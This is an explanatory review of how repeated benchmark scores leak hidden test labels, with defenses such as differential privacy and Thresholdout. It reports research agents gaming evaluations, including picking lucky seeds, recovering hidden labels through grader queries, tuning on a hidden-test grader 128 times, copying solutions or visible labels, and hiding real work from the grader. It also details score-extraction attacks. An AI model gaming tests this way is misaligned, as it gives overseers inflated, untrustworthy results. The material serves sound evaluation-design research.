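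They ran the attack on four public language model benchmarks, using half of the remaining items for feedback and the other half as a check. When the feedback included separate scores for each task, the final router ranked first on the feedback half in 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When the feedback was limited to new records in the overall score, it did so in 49% of trials. It never ranked first on the check half. These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the other three, far more than the 453 methods in Anthropic's follow-up jailbreak experiments.

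### Rounding, delaying and capping scores

Blum and Hardt prove that their attack works even on rounded scores, as long as each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one, where n is the number of test prompts. For 1,000 prompts, that is 3.2 percentage points. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places at the time. Even rounding to whole percentage points would not weaken the attack. About a quarter of the random rules would show exactly 50%, and the agent could drop them. Those rules carry the least information, so a vote of the others would score about 61%, slightly better than before.

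Rounding scores to the nearest ten points would give almost every random rule a score of 50%. But an agent could start from a filter that scores close to 55%, where the rounded score changes from 50% to 60%. Random changes to that filter would push the score above or below the boundary, so each submission would still reveal about one bit. Gallego proves that one-bit comparisons between submissions are enough to inflate the score by an amount of order √(k/n). In a simulation with 48 test items, six comparisons inflated the score by 14 points on a 100-point scale.

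Delaying the scores prevents the agent from using one result to design the next submission, but the boosting attack still works because the agent can choose all the random rules in advance and submit them as a batch. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), which analyzes how much overfitting a given number of accuracy scores allows, cites an earlier observation that choosing queries adaptively makes a negligible difference. Once the scores arrive, the agent needs only one more submission to combine the rules. If the evaluator withholds all scores until submissions have closed, the agent can still pick the highest-scoring submission but cannot combine the rules.

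A cap on submissions limits leakage directly. With ten random rules, the majority vote would reach only about 53%. But the cap has to cover the combined submissions of everyone who shares results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that one participant with unlimited accounts can run the boosting attack by using a new account for each submission, even on a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements. Copies of an AI agent raise the same problem. If five agents share a leaderboard, as in Anthropic's study, a limit of 20 submissions per agent gives each of them access to 100 scores.

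None of these measures makes the development score safe to use as the final result. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends that organizers judge contestants only on test items that never contributed to a reported score.

### Why ordinary defenses leak less

The boosting attack works only if the attacker can freely change a filter's decisions on a large share of the prompts. But real defenses usually resemble one another. *The Leaderboard Problem*, a notebook with code for the attack, explains that the attack looks for the best combination of two starting solutions and gains little if they are too similar.

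Suppose an agent has two filters that are each 93% accurate on the hidden prompts and disagree on 40 of them, with each filter right on 20. Random mixtures of the two can differ only on those 40 prompts. After 100 submissions, a majority vote would choose the right filter on about 36 of them, and the score would rise from 93% to about 94.6%. A perfect combination would reach 95%. Either gain is much smaller than the ten points random rules can gain, but it could still change which of two close competitors ranks first.

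The agent has even less control when the defense is made by training a model, because a change to the training data shifts the model's behavior on many prompts at once, and the agent cannot easily choose which ones. The evaluator may also reject models that refuse too many harmless requests, which rules out some changes that would raise the score.

Feldman and colleagues measured how much a deliberate attack could raise the score of a model that was already 75.1% accurate on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 possible labels. When they used the model's predictions only as a rough guide to the likely labels, 5,200 submissions raised the score by 0.42 points. When they concentrated on the 10,000 images where the model was least confident and chose only between its top two labels, the gain rose to 3.0 points.

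Part of ImageNet's resistance comes from its many labels. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible labels. A jailbreak filter has only two possible answers, so it lacks this protection. Attack suites are also usually much smaller than ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images.

It is also unclear how much good intentions protect a hidden test. Feldman and colleagues argue that attacks on benchmarks with many labels are sophisticated enough that a well-meaning developer is unlikely to carry one out by accident. But they also note that their final classifier is close to those produced by boosting and other common ways of combining models. An agent that tries 100 filters, keeps those with above-average scores and combines their outputs by voting is following a standard recipe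 for improving accuracy. If the filters differ partly at random, some of the agent's gain will come from the same source as the boosting attack's.

Allouah and Duchi list several reasons why ordinary development might leak less about the hidden test than the worst case, including that successive models are similar and that developers use feedback in limited ways. They leave open how often the worst case matters in practice. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided each new model and check whether its gains persist on fresh items.

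## Leakage seen in leaderboards and research agents

The boosting attack shows how much repeated scores can reveal to someone who sets out to exploit them. Researchers have also measured what happens when people and AI agents are just trying to score well. Human competitors have overfitted very little, while the evidence on agents is newer and more mixed.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets to measure how much this reuse had inflated the scores. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories. They used the same image sources and labeling instructions as the originals, then ran published models on the old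 and new images.

Models were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on new CIFAR-10 test images than on the old ones, and 11 to 14 points less accurate on new ImageNet images. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Either repeated scoring had adapted the models to the old test images, or the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing many models. Later models had more years of tuning against the old test images behind them, so if adaptation were the cause, the later models should have lost the most. They lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the two accuracies followed a straight line:

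new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

On CIFAR-10, each point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. On ImageNet, each point gained corresponded to 1.11 points. The models' ranking hardly changed on either benchmark.

The researchers also showed that harder images could account for the whole drop. They had asked online workers whether each candidate image showed its labeled object. On a test set made from the images that the most workers accepted, models scored an average of 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet test set. They scored an average of 11.8 points lower than on the original when tested on the main new set, which matched the original's acceptance rates. Both new sets were correctly labeled and came from the same pool.

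This comparison would not detect overfitting if repeated scoring had inflated every model's accuracy by the same amount, because the slope and the ranking would be unchanged. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and note that testing for it would probably require new items from exactly the same source.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle shuffles each competition's test set and splits it into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the items without knowing which part each one belongs to. They see only their public scores until the competition ends, and the private scores decide the winner. If contestants adapt to the public items, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

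*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, private scores rose almost exactly in step with public ones. Five of the 34 had unusually large average gaps between the two scores, but each had a flaw that could explain the gap. One did not split its items at random, one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and three had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 items.

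The table shows the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions.

| Competition | Submissions | Public items | Private items | Scores of the top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Public and private match |
| Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Public about 1 point too high |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Private about 1 point higher |
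| Cdiscount images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Public and private match |

In the speech competition, Kaggle returned more than seven times as many scores as there were public test items, yet the leading submissions did slightly better on the private items. The results showed nothing like the gain from a boosting attack, which would raise a score from 50% to about 62% using 35,247 random rules on a yes-or-no test the size of the voting competition's public set.

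Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of mild overfitting. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as would be expected if teams were adapting to the test set. But many submissions resemble one another, so one unlucky split can produce a cluster of similar gaps. On very large test sets, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, and the effects were typically below one percentage point.

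Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting. The benchmarks in Anthropic's August 2026 study averaged about 200 items.

### Why the competitors overfitted so little

One explanation is that the competing models were alike. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. This happened 85% of the time, compared with the roughly 62% expected if the models made their mistakes independently.

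Similar models' test scores tend to be too high or too low together, so trying more of them is less likely to produce a misleading winner than trying more dissimilar ones. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models can be scored on a test of 50,000 images with every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, provided that nobody chose the models in response to earlier scores. The ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 models, and accounting for their similarity allows about four times as many. They also proved a tighter bound for adaptive queries, but it holds only if the models an analyst could have submitted are similar enough.

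Mania and colleagues found that models still agreed strongly when a program did the searching, throughout both a large random search over training settings and an automated search over network designs. Automation alone therefore doesn't make a search dangerous. An agent that tries hundreds of variations on one training method might overfit no more than a person would.

Other explanations for the small gap may be correct. Developers tend to build on a result only when it sets a new record, and they may forget or ignore many old results. Benchmarks with many possible labels are harder to exploit. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) connects the small gap to compression, since a strategy with a short description can contain little detail about the test. Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations work together.

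Most of these protections depend on habits that a builder can abandon. Similarity between two submissions also stops being a protection once the builder controls exactly where they differ, as in the linear scan.

### Ten thousand scores on 100 puzzles

The organizers of the ARC Prize, a competition to solve visual puzzles, decided not to rely on such habits. Each puzzle in their ARC-AGI benchmark shows a few examples of a hidden rule that transforms one colored grid into another, and the entrant must apply the rule to a new grid. Four competitions had used the same 100 private puzzles since the benchmark's release in 2019. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimated that participants had received on the order of 10,000 scores on these puzzles, and they called this a significant risk of overfitting because each score could reveal "a tiny but non-zero amount of information"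 about the hidden puzzles.

The estimate is rough, since the 2024 competition alone drew 17,789 entries. A score on 100 puzzles carries at most 6.7 bits, so 10,000 scores could carry up to 67,000 bits. Much of that information would be hard to use, because learning that a puzzle remains unsolved rules out only one or two of an enormous number of possible grids. A jailbreak filter has only two possible decisions, so learning that one is wrong reveals the right one. Chollet and colleagues describe a risk but do not measure how much any score was inflated.

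They proposed larger test sets and separate sets for interim and final scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 semi-private puzzles for the leaderboard during the competition and 120 private ones for the final ranking. Separating the sets matters much more than enlarging them. Going from 100 puzzles to 120 narrows the margin of error for a single score only from 13.6 points to 12.4, but with separate sets, interim scores can no longer reveal anything about the puzzles that decide the prize.

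A different problem, which withholding scores would not have prevented, appeared soon afterwards. When the organizers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning used ARC's color numbering, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. They concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. Because the private puzzles resemble the public ones, such a model can score well on puzzles it has never seen without being equally good at unfamiliar kinds of problem. The organizers could not say how large the effect was, or whether anyone had intended it. They turned to a new format, ARC-AGI-3, in which systems have to explore interactive environments.

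### Nine agents with unlimited submissions

The clearest case of agents exploiting scores comes from Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked in parallel on one research problem. The agents had to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels, which were often wrong. The researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

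The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

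Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' machines. An agent could send its predictions to a remote scorer any number of times and get back a score each time. The agents also shared findings and code with one another. Unlike the agents in the August study, which submitted trained models, these agents had the test inputs and controlled the prediction on each one.

The agents used this freedom in two ways. First, they picked lucky random seeds, much like the lucky re-runs in the August study. Training the same method with different seeds gives slightly different models, and one will score higher partly by chance. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies, used the highest scorer to train the next generation, and then repeated the process. Second, the agents recovered some of the hidden labels by comparing the scores of carefully chosen submissions, concentrating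 on a few items they were least certain about.

Recovering a few labels has a limited effect, since five correct labels on a test of 1,000 items add at most half a percentage point of accuracy. Seed picking could add more, but part of its gain may be real, because some seeds produce better models. Wen and colleagues do not estimate how much of the 0.97 came from either trick.

Other tricks did not depend on scores. On math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, although the task was to learn from the weak model's labels. They also grouped solutions by the language model that wrote them and worked out which groups tended to be right. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks.

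Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents used the same tricks and budgeted their submissions more carefully. One reason may be that the bias from picking the highest score shrinks slowly as the number of submissions falls. Picking from ten equally good models instead of 100 removes only about 40% of it.

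### What carried over to new data

Because the scored test had become part of development, Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on the math and programming datasets. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The idea with the best score worked on both datasets. The other worked on math but failed on programming, where the strong model's initial guesses, which the method depended on, were much less accurate. The agents had therefore found at least one method that was useful beyond the test, even though they had also exploited the scores.

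The researchers then tried one of the top ideas on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The best version improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This null result is weak evidence of overfitting, because a method can fail at a new scale even if its original score was accurate. The method needed the larger model to give clear preferences between answers, but the preferences were too faint to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way.

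They advise testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Testing on somewhat different data is not always enough. In math and programming, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder problems that Wen and colleagues had set aside to check generalization.

### 128 calls to a hidden-test grader

In August 2026, Fei, Liu and colleagues audited 800 runs by research agents for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. Eight combinations of language model and agent software each attempted 100 tasks based on published science. An AI judge read each run's code, logs, data and final report, and labeled the failures it found. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs.

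In one run, an agent using the model GLM-5.2 called the hidden-test grader 128 times and used the returned accuracy to tune its thresholds, so the accuracy it reported came from tuning on the test itself. The audit still counted the run as valid. The agent had not read the hidden labels, and its final model was a real one.

How misleading this makes the result depends on what the agent tuned. If the agent in the running example only moves the jailbreak filter's threshold, every version ranks the 1,000 prompts in the same order and differs only in where it divides blocked prompts from passed ones. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all possible thresholds at once, so the margin is 6.6 points no matter how many the agent tries. For 128 submissions that the agent can change freely, the general limit is 66 points. If the agent tunes a separate threshold for each kind of prompt,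 the margin is somewhere in between.

Fei and colleagues also found agents that reached good scores without using feedback from the scores. One was supposed to learn the solution to an equation from data, but it copied the exact solution from the task's instructions. Another submitted a stored answer and put the real search behind a setting that the grader never switched on. Limiting the information in each score would have stopped neither agent.

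### User pressure and visible labels

Some agents exploit a test more readily when a user keeps demanding a better score. In *Chasing the Public Score* (April 2026), Chen, Lau and colleagues studied this with 13 models on 34 machine learning tasks. Each agent could edit a small program for up to 30 rounds. After each round, a simulated user reported the score on a public test file and asked for a higher one. The researchers kept a second test private.

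The labels of the public test were in the agent's workspace, so the agent didn't need to infer them from the scores. The experiment measures how willing agents are to exploit a test when doing so is easy, not how much information the scores leak. In 403 of the 1,326 runs (30%), an agent used the visible labels to raise its score, usually by copying them into its answers or training on them. In one run on old Japanese handwriting, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect public score and 0.00 on the private test.

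The models that did best on the private tests also tended to exploit the public ones more often. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. Stronger pressure made exploitation start sooner. The first exploit came, on average, in round 19.67 with polite requests, round 4.08 with insistent ones, and round 12.17 when the user swore at the agent, so the effect did not simply grow with hostility.

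Explicitly telling agents not to use the labels greatly reduced how often they exploited them. A smaller follow-up experiment had only 12 runs per condition. Agents exploited the labels in all 12 runs when the prompt gave no warning, in nine when it described the public data as a held-out test, and in one when it explicitly prohibited using the labels. Someone who wants honest scores should state the rule clearly, but an agent that obeys it can still overfit through ordinary tuning.

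### Agents that did not overfit

Other agents have run long searches against hidden labels without obvious harm. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) describes a Meta system that works on past Kaggle competitions. Earlier research had found that such agents won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often when researchers chose the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. This gap is weaker evidence than it seemed that the agents had overfitted the validation data. Choosing by test score also picks out submissions that were lucky on the test, so some gap would appear even without overfitting.

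In AIRA2, the agents train on 80% of the labeled data. A separate program scores their work on another 10%, whose labels they never see, and returns only the score. The system uses the last 10% only to choose the final submission. The split is the same for every candidate. In earlier systems, agents could report their own scores, bugs could inflate them, and the split could differ between candidates.

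With these changes, the system kept improving, and would have placed above 81.5% of human entrants after 24 hours of searching and 83.1% after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier "overfitting", and that the agents had not memorized the data. The result supports hiding labels and choosing the winner on separate data. It is less informative about leakage through scores, because the development score can rise faster than performance on new data even while both improve.

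### Comparing people and agents

The record of human competitors deserves considerable weight because it covers many kinds of data and tens of thousands of submissions, and because Kaggle allows a clean comparison between items that counted toward scores and items that did not. If ordinary attempts to improve a score caused severe overfitting, Roelofs and colleagues would very probably have seen it.

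But a defense-building agent can write and submit another version in minutes, while human competitors need more time for each submission. The 1,430 teams in the 2024 ARC Prize made about 12 entries each, and most had little reason to use them to learn a single label. A team of agents can also pool everything it learns. Wen and colleagues paid about $22 per agent-hour. At that price, even a tedious way of extracting information can be worthwhile for an agent whose only goal is a higher score.

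The tests also differ in size. The largest Kaggle competitions had tens or hundreds of thousands of test items, while an attack suite may have a few hundred. Roelofs and colleagues set aside the human competitions closest to that size as outliers. This was reasonable because tiny test sets give noisy scores, but their reassuring conclusion therefore comes mostly from much larger tests.

The evidence on agents does not give a rate of score exploitation, because the 30% in the pressure experiment, the 2.4% of methods that the August study's monitor flagged and the single run with 128 grader calls measure different behavior under different rules. Knowing that an agent cheated also doesn't tell us how inflated its score is. An agent can recover a few labels and still invent a method that works elsewhere, as in the April study. Agents can also overfit without breaking any rule, by keeping every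 change that happens to raise their score.

These results suggest that leakage will be modest when an agent makes similar submissions to a large test and does not try to exploit it. There is no similar reason to expect modest leakage when the test is small, the agent can submit freely and its only goal is the score. The April study shows that agents may exploit scores on purpose under those conditions, without anyone suggesting it.

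### The missing measurement

No study described so far has measured leakage through scores in a defense-building task. Anthropic's August study comes closest, but its held-out benchmarks contain different attacks from its scored benchmarks. A defense could do worse on the held-out benchmarks because the attacks are unfamiliar, because of leakage, or both. The April study did not report results on a sealed random half of its test, so the size of its inflation is also unknown.

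*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) shows part of the necessary design on another task. The researchers had two coding agents, Claude and Codex, improve a program that processes recordings of Quran recitation. In an initial study, the score could not distinguish a better algorithm from one that had memorized more of the test. The researchers then split the recordings once, with 151 for development and 107 held out, and told both agents that a held-out set existed. The researchers scored the final programs on it themselves and recorded their predictions in advance, including that Codex would show a much larger gap between its scores on the two sets than Claude.

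For a defense, the evaluator would also have to hide the development attacks, as in the experiment with two random halves described earlier. The main difficulty is noise. If an evaluator splits a benchmark of 200 attacks in half and a defense stops 70% of them, luck alone will produce a gap between the halves of more than about 13 points one time in twenty. Pooling the results from 30 such benchmarks would reduce that gap to about 2.3 points.

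The evaluator could reduce the noise further by scoring every submission on both halves and disclosing only one of the two scores. If one half has harder attacks, that will affect the agent's first submission as well as its last, but leakage should widen the gap between the two scores as the agent receives more feedback. The evaluator could run the same agents with different submission limits to measure how quickly the gap grows, and test whether telling them not to exploit the scores slows it down.

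## Reusing a holdout by adding noise to its answers

An evaluator can limit what each score reveals without knowing how the agent will use it. A holdout scored through a mechanism that does this is called a reusable holdout. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) took the mechanism from privacy research. A hospital that publishes the share of its patients who smoke wants readers to learn about patients in general but nothing about any one of them. An evaluator wants much the same from a score. If no single hidden prompt has much effect on the scores, the agent can learn what holds for the whole source of prompts but very little about the 1,000 the evaluator drew.

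### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes "not much effect" precise. Let M be the evaluator's procedure for answering, and let S and S′ be two holdouts that differ in one item. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible answers,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

The probabilities come from random choices inside M. A small ε means swapping one prompt barely changes the probability of any answer. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions and is often zero.

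Exact scores fail this test for every ε. Swapping one of the 1,000 hidden prompts can move a filter's accuracy from 93.0% to 92.9%, so an answer of 93.0% goes from certain to impossible. The linear scan relies on this kind of change.

The usual remedy is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has a scale b that sets the noise's typical size. Swapping one of n prompts changes the accuracy by at most 1/n, so the noisy score has ε = 1/(nb). With 1,000 prompts and a scale of one percentage point, ε is 0.1. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, swapping a prompt can make any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

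Two properties make the definition useful against an agent that submits repeatedly. First, nothing the agent calculates from private answers can weaken their privacy, so the next filter it builds is as private as the answers it used. Second, the privacy losses from successive answers add up predictably, even if each submission depends on earlier answers. In the simplest accounting, the total loss is the sum of the ε values. A hundred answers at 0.1 each total 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 22,000 and guarantees almost nothing. Keeping the total at 0.1 would require adding noise with a scale of 100 points to each answer.

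A more careful calculation accepts a small δ in return for slower growth. For k answers with a small ε each, the total is about

ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ))

The total then grows with √k because the information in different noisy answers partly cancels. This square-root growth gives the method its advantage over testing every submission on fresh prompts.

### From stability to accurate scores

Suppose all the answers that an agent has received have a combined ε of 0.1, with δ = 0, and the agent now submits its final filter. The following argument limits how much the filter's holdout score can be inflated on average:

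1. Take one hidden prompt, say number 17. The final filter has some chance of getting it wrong.
2. Imagine that the evaluator had drawn a different prompt in its place and the whole process had run again. Because of differential privacy, the new final filter's chance of getting the original prompt 17 wrong is at most e^0.1 times the old chance.
3. In the imagined run, the original prompt 17 had no influence on the filter. It is a fresh prompt from the source, so the filter gets it wrong at its population error rate, on average.
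4. The same holds for each of the 1,000 prompts. The average error rate on the holdout is therefore at least e^−0.1, or about 90%, of the average population error rate.

If every filter the agent might build has a population error rate of 7%, the average holdout error rate is at least 6.3%, so the score is inflated by at most 0.7 points on average. If the filters are useless, with a population score of 50%, the average holdout score is at most 54.8%, compared with about 60% for the boosting attack with 100 exact scores.

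An average leaves room for rare large errors, so an evaluator also needs a bound on their probability. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the final filter is ε-private with δ = 0, its exact holdout score S and its population score p satisfy

P(|S − p| > ε) ≤ 6 · exp(−ε²n)

With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the margin is 6.9 points when the agent can adapt, compared with 4.3 for a filter fixed in advance. The increase is small, but the 6.9-point margin holds only if the combined ε of everything the agent has seen is at most 0.069. If the ε values of the answers simply add up, ten answers would each need noise with a scale of about 14 points.

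*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler proof that the noisy answers themselves are close to the population scores. Suppose that after the agent has finished, the evaluator replaces the holdout with one drawn at random from all the holdouts that could have led to the same answers, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The replacement is statistically just like the original, so answers that were reliably close to the original's scores must also be close to the replacement's. Because the answers were fixed before the swap, this is possible only if they are near the average score over all those possible holdouts. Differential privacy keeps this average near the population score, because the answers hardly change how probable any particular prompt is.

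The argument holds only if the answers are both private and close to the holdout scores. A mechanism that answers 50% to everything is perfectly private but useless. More noise reduces overfitting but makes each answer less accurate, so the evaluator has to choose a noise level that balances the two.

### Thresholdout, step by step

Adding noise to every answer is wasteful when the agent already has a good estimate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, introduced an algorithm called Thresholdout that consults the holdout only to check such an estimate. The agent has full access to a training set, and the evaluator keeps the holdout. The evaluator chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and Thresholdout then works as follows:

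1. Add Laplace noise with scale 2σ to T.
2. If the budget is zero, refuse to answer.
3. Otherwise, calculate the submission's scores on the training set and the holdout. Add fresh noise with scale 4σ to the threshold for this one comparison.
4. If the gap between the two scores is no larger than the noisy threshold, return the training score unchanged.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout score plus noise with scale σ, subtract one from the budget, and draw new noise for T.

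The next table shows three submissions of a jailbreak filter, with T = 4 points, σ = 0.5 points and a budget of two. The scores and noise are invented.

| Submission | Training score | Holdout score | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 93.0% | 2.0 | 4 + 0.3 − 0.9 = 3.4 | 95.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 92.0% | 7.0 | 4 + 0.3 + 1.1 = 5.4 | 92.0% − 0.6 = 91.4% | 1 |
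| 3 | 96.5% | 93.4% | 3.1 | 4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 2.7 | 93.4% + 0.4 = 93.8% | 0 |

After the first submission, the agent receives a number it could have calculated itself and learns only that the holdout score is close to it. That number is two points higher than the holdout score, which the threshold permits. The second filter has overfitted its training prompts, and the agent gets a usable estimate of the filter's real performance. The third gap is below the nominal threshold of 4 points, but the noise happens to lower the threshold below the gap. Without that noise, an agent could find the exact point where the answer switches and use it to work out holdout scores, as it can with rounded scores. A fourth submission would get no answer.

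The total privacy loss is at most 2B/(σn). It doesn't grow with the number of submissions that pass the check, because the agent usually expected a pass. Dwork and colleagues prove that Thresholdout can answer exponentially many queries in the size of the holdout, as long as fewer than roughly n² submissions are overfitted.

That condition could be a problem for a defense-building agent. Nakkiran and Błasiok, in *The Generic Holdout*, note that the budget runs out quickly if an analyst's exploration produces mostly overfitted hypotheses. A trained jailbreak filter may catch nearly every attack it was trained on, so the gap between its training and holdout scores would exceed the threshold on almost every submission and use up budget. The agent could avoid this by setting aside some of its own prompts and submitting the score on those instead of the training score. Dwork and colleagues' theorem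 allows this because the estimate being checked can come from any source. The estimate will still often fail the check if the agent's own attacks differ from the hidden ones.

### An experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label of +1 or −1. They split the points equally into a training set and a holdout. Because the labels are random, no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new data of this kind.

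Their simulated analyst used a common method. It calculated each variable's correlation with the label on the training set and the holdout, and kept the variables whose correlations had the same sign in both and were at least 0.01 in size. It then combined those with the largest training correlations in a majority-vote classifier. With 500 variables and an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, but it was right only half the time on fresh data. Nothing in the holdout score would have revealed the problem. The extra 13 points came from the same kind of luck that the boosting attack exploits.

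When the analyst could reach the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed near the true 50%. It was off by up to about 4 points when the training and holdout scores were close enough to pass the check, which used a threshold of 0.04, or 4 points. A useless variable's correlations on the two sets typically differ by about 0.014 by chance, well under that threshold, so most of the 10,000 checks would have returned the training value. The holdout therefore had little influence on which variables the analyst chose and remained a fair test of the final classifier.

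In a second experiment, 20 of the variables were weakly related to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the method protected the holdout while giving them useful information.

The result is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it, because Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires, and Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise. Thresholdout stopped one ordinary kind of overfitting with 10,000 holdout items, but no analyst in the experiment was trying to defeat the mechanism.

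### How many queries a holdout can answer

The clearest advantage of noise is that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of queries the holdout can support grows faster with the number of holdout items, n.

| How the evaluator answers | Queries supported, roughly |
|---|---|
| Exact scores, all submissions fixed in advance | exponential in n |
| Exact scores, adaptive queries | n |
| Fresh items for every submission | n |
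| Noisy scores, adaptive queries | n² |
| Thresholdout | exponential in n, with up to about n² overfitted submissions |

The second row reflects the boosting attack, which inflates scores by an amount that depends on the ratio of submissions to test items. The fourth row follows from the privacy loss, which grows with the square root of the number of answers, so doubling the number of items allows four times as many answers at the same accuracy.

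Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman in 2014, and Thomas Steinke and Ullman in 2015, proved that no efficient mechanism can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries in general, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their proofs, the analyst is an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the argument uses that knowledge. The analyst gives every possible data point its own secret key and encrypts each query, so the mechanism can read the query's values only on the points in its sample. The mechanism must then base its answers on the sample alone, and the answers gradually reveal which points the sample contains. Slow algorithms can exceed the limit if the number of possible data points is not too large, but the number of possible text prompts is enormous.

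Unlike the worst-case analyst, a defense-building agent does not know the exact distribution of the hidden attacks and cannot plant secrets in it. However, Cohen and colleagues cite later work by Nissim and colleagues showing that answering many more than n² queries is also hard when one party chooses the distribution and another, who does not share its secrets, chooses the queries. Researchers have proved better bounds for analysts who adapt only in restricted ways. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) note in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that these bounds help only if someone can inspect the analyst and verify the restriction, which would be difficult with an AI agent.

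### Tighter bounds

For k adaptive queries with error at most α, the original analysis of noisy answers required a holdout size proportional to √k/α^2.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. Raef Bassily and colleagues reduced this to √k/α² in 2016. Jung and colleagues improved the constants but not the growth rate. Their analysis shows that adding noise outperforms using fresh samples at much smaller holdout sizes than the 2016 analysis could show.

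The largest improvement in the growth rate since then came in November 2026. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, proved, with a computer-checked proof, that a holdout size of about

√k/α + 1/α²

is enough, again apart from logarithmic factors. This nearly matches the known lower limit. For 10,000 queries with an error of one percentage point, the older expression gives a million and the new one 20,000. Neither figure is an actual sample size, because both leave out constants and logarithms.

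Earlier methods kept each answer close to the average over the holdout. Gribelyuk and colleagues instead give the items slightly unequal weights, which can cancel the bias introduced by the agent's choices. Their mechanism splits the holdout into blocks, compares the blocks' answers, and adjusts the weights when two blocks disagree. Each adjustment brings the weights closer to a set that gives accurate answers to all the queries, so only a limited number of adjustments can occur. The constants are far too large for practical use. The sample sizes in the proof imply that ten answers accurate to within ten points would need trillions of test items.

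Cohen and colleagues recently showed that reaching n² queries requires random noise if the analyst has unlimited computing power, because such an analyst can force a mechanism without it into a large error after about n queries. If the analyst's computing power is limited, noise from a good pseudorandom generator is enough. An evaluator can therefore generate the noise with ordinary software, but must keep the seed secret, since an agent that knew it could subtract the noise.

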